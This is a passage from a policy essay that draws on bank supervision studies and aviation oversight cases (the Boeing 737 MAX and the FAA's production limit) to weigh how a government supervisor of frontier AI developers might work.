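A US office in Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in five southern states. Thrifts took deposits and mainly made home loans. When the office moved to Dallas, Texas, in September 1983, 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned rather than go. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they divided almost 500 thrifts between them. In later years, a normal load was no more than three thrifts per supervisor.

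The supervisors who resigned had done the kind of work that an AI supervisor would do. They judged the quality of a thrift's loans and managers, and could press its board to correct a problem. Separate examiners checked the thrifts' accounts for technical compliance but could not question the value of a loan.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used the move as a natural experiment. Supervisors usually spend the most time on the riskiest banks, so a simple comparison could make supervision look harmful. But this office moved for reasons unrelated to the thrifts' condition. Texas had wanted it since the 1950s, and the official justification was that Dallas had better transport links. Federally chartered thrifts followed the same federal rules everywhere, so the researchers could separate the effect of supervision from that of regulation. They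 estimated

effect of losing supervisors = change in risk at affected thrifts − change in risk at other thrifts

This method assumes that risk would have changed by the same amount in both groups if the office had not moved. The two groups had followed parallel trends in the year before the move.

Kandrac and Schlusche measured risk as the share of a thrift's assets in commercial property, construction and similar investments, which Congress had recently allowed. On average over the period from the move to mid-1985, this share rose about 3.5 percentage points more at the affected thrifts than elsewhere. By the end of 1985, the difference was more than 7 points. The average thrift's capital was only about 3.5 percent of its assets, so even modest losses on the extra loans could have made many thrifts insolvent.

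The affected thrifts also grew 15 to 21 percent faster. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they relied more on goodwill and other items that could not absorb losses well. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1 percent of assets compared with other thrifts. An official who read only the reported ratio would have thought they were becoming safer.

Oil does not seem to explain the increase in risk, although parts of the region depended on it and had a property boom. Thrifts in Arkansas took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, and oil mattered little to either state's economy. The results were nearly the same without Texas. Similar commercial banks in the region, which had a different supervisor, did not increase their risky lending.

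At the start of 1986, the other districts promised 250 staff for a six-week campaign in the region. Examinations rose to more than three times their 1985 number, and officials sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. Once the visiting staff arrived, the affected thrifts no longer added risk faster than other thrifts, even though the visitors had no experience with the individual thrifts. This suggests that a new team at an AI supervisor could have some effect before it knew a company well.

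Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse caused about 24 extra failures and cost the deposit insurer $5.4 billion, or nearly $150 million for each person who resigned. The estimate is rough, partly because the move also disrupted the examiners' work. Insolvent thrifts in the region also stayed open longer, which made their failures more expensive.

The experiment removed almost all supervision from fairly simple lenders just after Congress had given them new ways to take risks. It is good evidence that some supervision is better than almost none, but it cannot show how much a well-staffed agency would gain by adding another team, or whether officials would do as well supervising a technology that its own makers do not fully understand.

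### Banks that received extra attention

In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2016), New York Fed researchers Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser measured the effect of adding supervision. They used the Federal Reserve's 12 districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion of assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. Two similar banks can therefore rank very differently by size within their districts.

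Time records for 2006 to 2014 show that supervisors concentrated on the top five or so banks in each district. These banks received at least twice as many hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict. Researchers matched each top-ranked bank with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, and compared the banks' results from 1991 to 2014.

The share of loans that were bad was about half a percentage point lower at the top-ranked banks than at their matches, or roughly a quarter less. Their profits also varied about 40 percent less. The differences were larger when the banking industry was doing badly, which is when a failure does the most damage. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20 percent more supervisory hours reduced the variability of profits by 9 to 10 percent. That improved a bank's safety as much as adding 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital.

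Closer supervision did not appear to reduce banks' average profits or growth, so some of the risks that supervisors removed may have earned the banks little. An AI supervisor might find similar opportunities, such as the restricted version in the release example, which was safer and more profitable than the full launch. But the finding that supervision did not reduce profits is less secure than the finding that it reduced risk. In a summary of an early draft, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) reported that lower risk in share prices came with correspondingly lower returns. In their 2019 revision, they found no meaningful difference in returns.

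The study does not show what supervisors did to reduce risk. Their attention may have given a bank's own risk managers more influence. If so, the head of safety in the release example might win more arguments because a supervisor was likely to ask what she thought. But the researchers did not observe any such arguments at the banks, and they could not rule out other differences between the banks.

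The study also excludes the largest banks, because no similar bank ranked low enough in another district. The biggest top-ranked bank in the comparison had just under $100 billion in assets. Leading AI developers may have more in common with the excluded banks, which can hire more experts and lawyers than their supervisors can. Federal Reserve employees wrote both this study and the thrift study, and the Fed had an interest in the result. An overview in Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, describes other studies that also found lower risk after enforcement actions or closer supervision.

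### Strict and lenient examiners

Two groups of officials applying the same rules can treat the same bank differently. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studied a system in which federal and state examiners took turns examining many US banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The timetable did not depend on a bank's condition, so neither group should have tended to visit when banks were in worse shape. After each examination, officials rated the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

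Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and state examiners made 38 percent. Federal examiners also made 69 percent of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal decisions. The two groups disagreed most about the quality of a bank's management, where they had the most room for judgement.

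The stricter federal examiners also influenced what banks did. Under them, banks held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower profits, but did not slow their lending. The increase in reported bad loans probably reflected more honesty about existing loans, since a few months is a short time for new loans to go bad. The effects were small, with each additional quarter under a federal examiner changing these measures by 3 to 5 percent of a bank's usual variation.

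Some banks began adjusting their accounts before the federal examiners arrived. An AI developer that knew when a strict team of examiners was coming could also prepare in advance, which is an argument for continuous oversight.

State examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high, probably because they worried about the local economy. They were also more lenient where their agencies had less money and expertise. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the prospect of a job in banking made officials lenient. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, although other differences between states could explain some of that link.

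The system covered only banks that already had one of the two best ratings, and most were small, so it shows little about how officials treat a large bank in serious trouble. It does show that a government can pass a strict AI law and still get lenient supervision if the responsible agency has too few engineers or fears harming a local employer.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervision can reduce risk on average and still fail badly at one bank. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, then the second-biggest bank failure in US history. *The Regulatory Post Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*, a summary by the law firm Shearman, explains that the bank served mostly young start-ups and relied heavily on uninsured deposits. The bank had not prepared well enough for changes in interest rates or for a sudden need for cash.

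The Federal Reserve was the bank's main federal supervisor, and it reviewed its own performance in less than seven weeks. According to the review's preface, a longer review might reach different conclusions. Still, the Federal Reserve (2023) criticized itself as well as the managers and directors, who had failed to control the bank's risks.

Supervisors knew about some of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses but did not fully understand how serious they had become as the bank grew. When they identified problems, they did not do enough to get them fixed. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said they "failed to take forceful enough action", as Zahn (2023) reported in *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*.

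The Federal Reserve had stronger powers available. According to Hirtle and colleagues, it can follow a confidential finding with a public order, a fine, or restrictions on a bank's growth, dividends and acquisitions. Limiting growth would have suited a bank whose problems grew as it expanded, but supervisors might have found this hard to justify while the bank still looked successful.

An AI supervisor could make the same mistake. If its findings went unresolved for months without consequences, a developer's managers could reasonably expect it never to order a hold, and its legal power to do so would have little effect on them.

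The bank's executives were also not subject to the federal pay rules that Congress had asked for in the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 crisis. The rules were supposed to reduce executives' incentives to take excessive risks, but regulators had never put them into effect. Becht and colleagues report that calls to do so after the bank's failure went unheeded.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank, also collapsed in March 2023. Its supervisor, the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, had intervened repeatedly, so its officials clearly knew that the bank had problems. Becht and colleagues argue that the board still responded to mounting losses with increasingly risky strategies, like the bank in their $30 example.

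Becht and colleagues fault bank supervisors for responding to problems after they appeared without changing the incentives that produced them. They propose giving supervisors and creditors influence over the board. A supervisor that can only order a company to fix problems may have to do so repeatedly if the directors still gain from taking risks.

The bank had adopted many of the pay reforms that regulators recommended after 2008. Shareholders voted on executives' pay, and the bank deferred part of that pay and could reclaim bonuses. It also held more capital than required. Becht and colleagues think some of these reforms made matters worse. Pay deferred as shares gives managers the same interests as shareholders, who gain from a desperate gamble when a bank is close to failure.

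This plausibly explains one failure but does not establish that the pay reforms caused it. The British research on bonuses also found that the threat of cancellation discouraged excessive risk. The explanation and the finding could both be true, because losing a bonus for misconduct is different from receiving it in shares.

A developer that had fallen far behind its rivals might be similarly tempted to gamble. Its shareholders would have less to lose from a disaster, and a risky launch could restore the company's position. A supervisor should therefore watch a struggling developer more closely, even if its models are less capable than the leader's.

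Becht and colleagues propose linking managers' pay to creditors' interests and letting creditors and deposit insurers choose some directors. Most people who could be harmed by an AI disaster have no contract with the developer, so someone would have to represent them. OpenAI's safety committee, whose only duty is to the company's mission, comes closest to doing so.

### The argument over lighter supervision

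After the 2023 failures, US policy moved towards lighter oversight. Becht and colleagues, writing in January 2026, describe the official response as muted and expect the Trump administration's deregulation to give banks "a freer hand".

Supporters and opponents of deregulation disagree about what went wrong at Silicon Valley Bank. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's failure partly on weaker regulation (Rugaber and Sweet, 2023, *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure*). It also found that a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards and made supervision less effective (bankregblog, *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*).

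American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* accepts that managers and supervisors made mistakes, but rejects the review's criticism of a 2018 reform that eased rules for medium-sized banks. It puts more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's decisions to tighten financial conditions. These explanations are compatible, because interest rates rose for every bank and a supervisor's job includes checking that a bank could cope with such a rise.

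The economic case for lighter supervision is that supervision makes banks spend money on compliance and may reduce their lending. The evidence is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found lower profits under stricter examiners but no fall in lending growth. Hirtle and colleagues found that closer supervision reduced neither profits nor lending growth, though they also cite earlier research that linked tougher standards to slower loan growth.

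The thrift experiment is the best argument against deep staff cuts. While the Dallas office was trying to replace its supervisors, the Reagan administration ordered staff cuts, so the office needed an exemption to recruit more examiners. The salaries of a few dozen people were tiny compared with the estimated $5.4 billion in losses. But those thrifts had lost nearly all their supervisors, so the experiment cannot show how much harm a smaller cut would do at a well-staffed agency.

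Some economists would rely less on supervisors' judgement. Anat Admati, Martin Hellwig and Richard Portes propose making banks fund themselves with much more of their shareholders' money, alongside tighter supervision. Shareholders would then bear more of the losses. Becht and colleagues reply that regulators would still have to set the right level of shareholder funding and resist lobbying, which they have often failed to do.

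### Permission, consideration and changed decisions in banking

None of these studies tests whether directors are legally free to put safety ahead of profit. The research on shareholder-friendly boards suggests that this freedom would achieve little by itself, because directors who answer mainly to shareholders have little reason to use it.

There is better evidence that supervision makes companies consider risks than that it makes them choose safer strategies. Banks recognised more of their bad loans when stricter examiners were in charge. But officials repeatedly raised problems at Credit Suisse, and its board still chose riskier strategies. AI companies could do the same if a supervisor required them only to discuss safety.

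The thrift experiment provides the strongest evidence that supervision changes companies' decisions, because it used similar companies to estimate what the thrifts would have done if their supervisors had stayed. The study of extra supervisory attention suggests the same for larger banks, but its results are more open to other explanations.

Both studies measured changes across many loans, so they do not establish that supervisors can stop a single decision that managers believe is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. That matters for AI because a developer cannot always undo the release of a dangerous model, whereas a bank can make fewer risky loans next quarter. Supervisors' handling of Silicon Valley Bank gives some reason to doubt that they would act in time.

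Supervisors also seem to have changed managers' behavior more than their goals. Thrifts took more risks soon after their supervisors left, and stopped increasing their risk when new officials arrived. A frontier developer might likewise finish its safety tests while a supervisor was watching, then go back to skipping them if the government cut the supervisor's budget.

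## What does the record of aviation oversight show?

Much of an AI supervisor's job would be judging complicated machines that their makers understand better than any official does, and aviation regulators already do this. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs, inspects factories and oversees airlines. Flying has become far safer since Congress created the agency in 1958. But the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

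### Why flying became safer

Arnold Barnett, who studies aviation risk at MIT, has estimated airline passengers' risk of dying in an accident or attack each time they boarded a plane. Worldwide, the risk fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968-1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018-2022, or by roughly 7 percent a year.

Accident rates had begun to fall earlier. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that the accident rate fell by about 7 percent a year, after allowing for differences in routes, experience and profits. That is a drop of about 87 percent over the whole period.

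Nobody can say how much of this improvement regulators caused. Aircraft, air traffic control and safety rules all improved at the same time for every airline, and Rose had no measure of how strict the FAA was in a given year. She credits new technology with a substantial part of the improvement. Regulators sped up the adoption of some technologies by making them compulsory, as the FAA did with collision-warning systems, but jet engines would have replaced propellers without regulation.

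Airlines also have their own reasons to avoid crashes. Rose writes that safe airlines are rewarded with cheaper insurance, lower wages and higher fares, because insurers, staff and passengers all watch for danger. An FAA standard changes an airline's behaviour only if the airline would otherwise have chosen less safety. Even then, she notes, compliance depends on its cost, the chance that the FAA detects a violation, and the size of the penalty. The release formula has the same terms, plus one for harm to others. The two industries differ on that added term, because most of the people who die in a plane crash are the airline's own customers and crew.

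One episode suggests that competition and safety can coexist under a regulator. In 1978 the US government stopped controlling airline fares and routes but kept its safety rules. Airlines began to compete much harder on price, and Rose found no increase in accidents afterwards.

### Airline profits and accidents

Rose's main question was whether airlines become less safe when they earn less. She modelled the number of accidents an airline should expect in a year as

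expected accidents = departures × exp(β₀ + β₁ × last year's profit margin + other factors)

A negative β₁ means that higher profits are associated with fewer accidents. She used the previous year's margin because accidents reduce profits, so the two could be linked in the same year even if profits had no effect on safety.

Her basic estimate of β₁ was −0.969. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, was therefore associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, but the link between margins and accidents was stronger when she compared each airline with itself over time. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because good managers produce both profits and safety.

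The effect depended on airline size. When each airline was compared with itself over time, the same rise in margin was associated with about 19 percent fewer accidents at the smallest airlines and 13 percent fewer at medium-sized ones. At the largest airlines the estimate was about 5 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. Rose also examined hazardous events that caused no serious harm, such as near collisions, and again found the link at small and medium-sized airlines but not at large ones.

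She suggests that the FAA may have watched the largest airlines more closely and left them less room to cut safety when money was short. If so, oversight can keep safety from depending on profits, as supporters of national AI supervision hope. But large airlines may also have found it easier to borrow in a bad year, and she cannot distinguish between the explanations with her data.

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University later studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university, he found that airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent deviation from an airline's profit goal went with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. This contradicts Rose's result for airlines in deep trouble, but it resembles the finding that workplace injuries are more common at companies that only just meet analysts'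 forecasts. Managers close to a target may be the most tempted to save money on safety, and a supervisor that looked only for struggling companies would miss them.

### How a manufacturer certifies its own aircraft

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers. A statement by the FAA (2025) explains that its Organization Designation Authorization programme lets approved companies perform certification functions on the agency's behalf. For a new aircraft, the process works roughly like this:

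1. The manufacturer applies for approval of a design and proposes how it will show that the aircraft meets each safety rule.
2. The FAA decides which checks to keep and which to hand to the manufacturer.
3. The manufacturer's engineers test the aircraft and write safety assessments, which estimate how likely each failure is and how much harm it could do.
4. For the delegated checks, other employees of the manufacturer review this evidence and approve it for the FAA. Boeing calls them authorised representatives.
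5. The FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design.
6. The FAA approves the factory with a production certificate. Either its inspectors or the company's representatives then issue an airworthiness certificate for each finished plane.

Delegation lets people who know the aircraft do the checks, and it frees the regulator to concentrate on the riskiest parts. But the company whose work the representatives approve also pays and promotes them. They depend on that company more than an auditor depends on the AI developer that pays it, since an auditor may have other clients.

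The FAA also has to oversee the representatives. According to World of Aviation, its office for Boeing had 47 employees. That is more than twice the size of the average team following one of the New York Fed's largest firms, but the office was responsible for every airliner Boeing designed.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. It updated a 1960s design with larger engines, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

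The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the most detailed account of how this design won approval. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan" (Airline Weekly, *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*), but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails, minutes and surveys.

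Senior managers on Boeing's 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and the head of the programme told investigators that one of their mantras was "the value of a day". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the plane's electronics. The next year an engineer proposed a backup speed indicator like the one on Boeing's 787, and managers rejected it, partly because of its cost. After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule.

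Pilot training was another source of pressure. Airlines wanted pilots of the older 737 to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed it. Anything that made MCAS look new or dangerous could lead the FAA to require that training. So in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They warned in their minutes that calling it a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the authorised representatives, whose job was to act for the FAA, agreed with the plan.

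In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will react within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, but the House Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Representatives also asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and in 2016 whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Boeing did not resolve either concern, and the representative who raised the second one did not tell the FAA about it.

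In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives, conducted at the busiest stage of certification, helps explain their silence. Among those who answered, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The results, which a whistleblower gave to the committee, don't prove that pressure caused any particular omission.

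Boeing's reticence is only part of the explanation, because the committee also concluded that the FAA had not asked enough questions. It found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own engineers, for example over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 percent of respondents thought the agency would not address safety concerns and 43 percent thought it delegated too much. The committee described this as regulatory capture.

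Both Democrats and Republicans criticized the FAA. An investigation by the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The tests took place after the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the plane could fly again.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the US transport department's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House committee also accepts that some of the omissions broke no rule, and that Boeing was not required to report the 10-second test. A supervisor could have asked for that result only if it already suspected that the result existed.

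Boeing's shareholders did not benefit from this. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crisis at more than $18 billion, far more than the discounts and training it had tried to avoid. The MAX therefore fits the release example, in which managers want to ship and believe the lower estimate of the risk, better than it fits a company deliberately trading lives for profit. Making Boeing liable for more of the harm might have had little effect on people who did not expect a crash.

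In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Boeing's 737 plant in Renton, Washington, warned the plant's general manager that rushed work was endangering safety. By Pierson's account, he suggested halting production temporarily, as the military would have done, and the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production. Pierson's warning was about assembly, but both crashes involved a design flaw, so it doesn't show that factory pressure caused them. His warning looked more relevant in 2024, when a door panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight.

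### New rules and a missing door

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law gave the FAA the power to approve each authorised representative and made it illegal for managers to interfere with the representatives' work. It also required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the plane's controls without the pilots' command. For critical new features, it required the FAA to check the manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating the work.

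In a February 2021 report, the inspector general's office made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted. The office also doubted whether the FAA's structure could identify the next serious risk at Boeing, and wrote that "much work remains" (quoted in Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*).

The law also required an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. The FAA convened 24 experts from airlines, unions, manufacturers, NASA and elsewhere in early 2023, and they interviewed more than 250 people. Their report, published in February 2024, described a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety. Boeing had moved its representatives under different managers, which made interference harder. But the panel thought the company could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

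On 5 January 2024, a few weeks before the panel reported, the door plug filling an unused emergency exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, found that four bolts had been missing from the plug when the plane left the factory. Manufacturing Today's *737 Max production climbs as FAA signals confidence in Boeing* explains that workers had removed the bolts to open the plug and never put them back. The board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and criticised the FAA for failing to deal with known, repeated problems in Boeing's records of removed parts.

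The FAA had taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and its own staff certified the Alaska plane a few months before the accident, so delegation does not explain what happened. FAA staff relied on audits at the time. IndustryWeek's *Boeing presents safety roadmap in bid to reassure regulators* reports that they switched to inspecting the planes themselves after the accident. Certification by a government official is little better than certification by the company if neither has inspected the work.

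### A limit on production

The FAA grounded 171 planes of the same model within a day. On 24 January it also restricted the rest of Boeing's 737 business, refusing any increase in MAX production or any new production line until it was satisfied that Boeing had fixed its quality problems (FAA, 2024). Boeing was making about 38 MAX planes a month and, according to Air Freight News, had told suppliers that it would speed up within weeks.

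The limit is the closest aviation comes to a test of the hold in the release example, because it cost the company revenue instead of a fixed fine. Sharecast's *Boeing shares tank as FAA halts MAX production expansion* reports that the share price had fallen 6 percent by midday in New York. The fines that the FAA announced in September 2025 for violations around the time of the accident came to just over $3.1 million, according to American Machinist's *FAA Approves 737 MAX Rate Increase*. If a MAX sells for about $50 million, four extra planes a month are worth $2.4 billion a year, nearly 800 times the fines.

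A limit also reduces the reward for rushing, because managers gain little by speeding up a factory if they may not sell more planes. This lowers the left side of the inequality in the release formula, whereas a fine only adds to the right side. Because Boeing could keep delivering 38 planes a month, the FAA could maintain the limit for much longer than it could have kept the factory shut. An AI supervisor might similarly cap how many customers could use a new model until the developer had explained a fault.

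The FAA's halt to Boeing's MAX production expansion also hurt other companies. Lincoln Daily News' *FAA halt to Boeing MAX production expansion to hit airlines, suppliers* reports that Southwest Airlines cut the number of planes it expected to receive in 2024. The halt also hurt suppliers, which had expected to sell more parts.

The FAA initially left the details to Boeing, giving it 90 days in February 2024 to produce a plan that answered both the expert panel and a special audit of its factories. The plan covered training, simpler procedures, anonymous reporting and closer control of suppliers. The FAA also tracked six indicators, including the hours spent redoing work and the number of jobs unfinished when a plane left the factory. According to the FAA's testimony to Congress, published by the Department of Transportation, each indicator had limits that would trigger corrective action.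 The indicators measured rushed work directly, so the FAA could learn whether Boeing had improved without waiting for an accident.

The limit rose in stages:

| Date | Planes per month | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 38 | Quality problems found after the door-plug accident |
| October 2025 | 42 | FAA inspectors' reviews of the production lines |
| May 2026 | 47 | FAA support for an increase that Boeing proposed |

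The effect of the limit itself is harder to determine. Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reports that output fell well below the limit of 38 a month in 2024 because of investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks. Boeing reached the limit only in the second quarter of 2025, so other problems held production down for more than a year. The limit could still have affected Boeing's plans during that time, because managers knew they would have to satisfy the FAA before they could raise production above it.

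Boeing changed in other ways too. NPR's *Boeing promises big changes* (2024) links the accident itself to the departure of several executives and the chief executive's decision to step down. Unlike the thrifts that lost their supervisors, Boeing had no similar manufacturer without a limit to compare it with. The safest conclusion is that a large company kept working on its quality problems for 21 months while a regulator made its growth depend on that work, and that the regulator did not give in to commercial pressure during that time.

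By late 2026, Boeing's manufacturing capacity sometimes limited production more than the FAA did. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that slow wing production was delaying a steady rate of 47 planes a month. Boeing was aiming for 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. In November the FAA added a new line in Everett, Washington, to Boeing's production certificate, almost three years after freezing the project. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before delivering planes from that line, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

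### Giving back the power to certify

The FAA also let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates in stages. From late September 2025, Boeing's representatives and FAA inspectors issued them in alternate weeks for some 737 MAX and 787 planes. In July 2026 the agency let Boeing certify all of them. Over eight months, it had made "comparable production quality findings" whichever side issued the certificates, according to Shepardson (2026), in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*.

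This comparison was fairer than most because the FAA and Boeing alternated weeks, much as federal and state examiners took turns at US banks. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and its representatives may have been more careful than usual. Similar findings could also mean that both sides missed the same faults. The FAA's better argument is that its inspectors now have time to watch critical stages of assembly, where they might notice a missing bolt before a panel covers it.

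The return of delegation worries those who believe the FAA was already too close to Boeing. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Reuters that he wanted to be "more collaborative in the decision-making process", not to soften the rules. The 2020 law had not ended pressure on representatives. When it announced the $3.1 million in fines, the FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the representative had found that the plane did not meet the standards.

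Congress has also made exceptions to its own rules. The 2020 law gave manufacturers two years before new airliners would need a modern system for alerting crews to faults. The MAX lacks one because the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that it would be impractical and expensive. Boeing missed the deadline with two versions of the plane, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them. In return, it required other safety improvements across the whole MAX fleet and tied the timetable to approval of the largest version, the MAX 10. The FAA approved the MAX 10 in October 2026, after what OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026) describes as extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) notes that the approval triggered the new requirements for the rest of the fleet. Boeing avoided the most expensive change, but passengers on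 existing planes will get improvements that the original rule would not have given them.

### Safety management systems and pay

Inspectors cannot watch every bolt, so aviation regulators increasingly require companies to run a safety management system. This is a formal process for finding hazards and dealing with them before an accident. Under FAA rules it has four parts:

- **Policy:** the company sets safety objectives and makes clear who is responsible for them.
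- **Risk management:** staff identify hazards, estimate how likely and how serious they are, and decide how to control them.
- **Assurance:** the company checks whether those controls work.
- **Promotion:** it trains employees and encourages them to report problems.

The company must also name an accountable executive, who has the final say over its operations and controls the money and staff needed to run them safely. This person can delegate tasks but remains ultimately responsible. A company would therefore find it harder to name someone junior to the real decision-maker than it would under Britain's rules for bankers. At the developer in the release example, the accountable executive would probably be the chief executive, not the head of safety.

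Such a system also treats growth as a source of risk. Before speeding up a factory, the company should ask whether it has enough trained workers and parts, and what would make it slow down again. Boeing presented its 2025 production increase this way, telling The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that its safety management system had guided a "disciplined process" (*FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*, 2025). An AI developer could ask the same questions before giving a model to more customers or letting it work for longer without human checks.

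There is less evidence that safety management systems change decisions. Boeing had voluntarily adopted one several years before the door-plug accident, and the expert panel found that many employees did not understand how it applied to them. The FAA has since required manufacturers to have one, and its inspectors assess how Boeing uses its system. They also check whether employees can report safety problems without fear of retaliation, which they can't learn from a manual.

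Boeing also changed its bonuses in 2024, making safety and quality account for 60 percent of the annual bonus score in its commercial aircraft division, where financial results had previously counted for 75 percent. This is a clear change from rewarding the MAX's chief engineer for keeping to the schedule. It does not prove that managers now choose safety when it conflicts with schedule or profit, and executives also receive much of their pay in shares. Dave Calhoun, chief executive at the time of the accident, gave up a bonus of about $2.8 million for 2023, but his total pay for that year was still nearly $33 million.

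### The shareholders who sued Boeing's directors

After the MAX crashes, pension funds that owned Boeing shares sued its directors in Delaware under the Caremark standard, which requires boards to monitor their company's main risks. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the main claims go ahead. She assumed for the purpose of her ruling that the allegations were true.

According to the complaint, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety, and the full board did not regularly discuss it. Managers had no instructions to report safety problems to the directors, who heard mostly about production and sales as a result. Zurn treated the Lion Air crash as a warning that the directors had ignored. Their first call about it came 25 days later, and attendance was optional. The directors argued that Boeing dealt extensively with the FAA, but Zurn rejected that defence,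 as the Delaware Supreme Court had in the Blue Bell case. An AI developer's board therefore probably could not leave its monitoring to a supervisor either.

The two sides settled for $237.5 million, among the largest amounts ever paid in a case of this kind. The directors admitted no wrongdoing, and their insurers paid the full amount to Boeing, which had bought the insurance. This was a little over 1 percent of what the crisis had cost the company by early 2020. None of it went to the families of the dead, who had to bring their own claims.

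Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and to appoint an ombudsman for employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. It had already set up a board committee on aerospace safety in 2019. The court approved the settlement in February 2022, and the door plug blew out less than two years later. The committee and the new director could not have learned of the missing bolts from the company's files, because the factory had no record that anyone had opened the plug.

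## What problems would an AI supervisor face that bank and aviation regulators did not?

Nobody can yet measure an AI model's safety as well as officials can measure a bank's capital or an airline's accident rate. Some rival developers are abroad, and a US president could dismiss the head of any new federal supervisor. All three differences weaken the case for copying bank and aviation oversight. Models also change within weeks and can cause harm before release, but that mostly affects how a supervisor should work. AI is easier to supervise in one respect, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

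The release example helps to compare these problems. The developer gains a net $0.1 billion by skipping its tests, and a 60-day hold after release would cost it $1.2 billion. But officials may also hold back a model that the company has tested properly. If *q* is the chance of a hold when the company skips its tests, and *r* is the chance when it finishes them, the company does better to finish them when

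1.2 × (*q* − *r*) > 0.1

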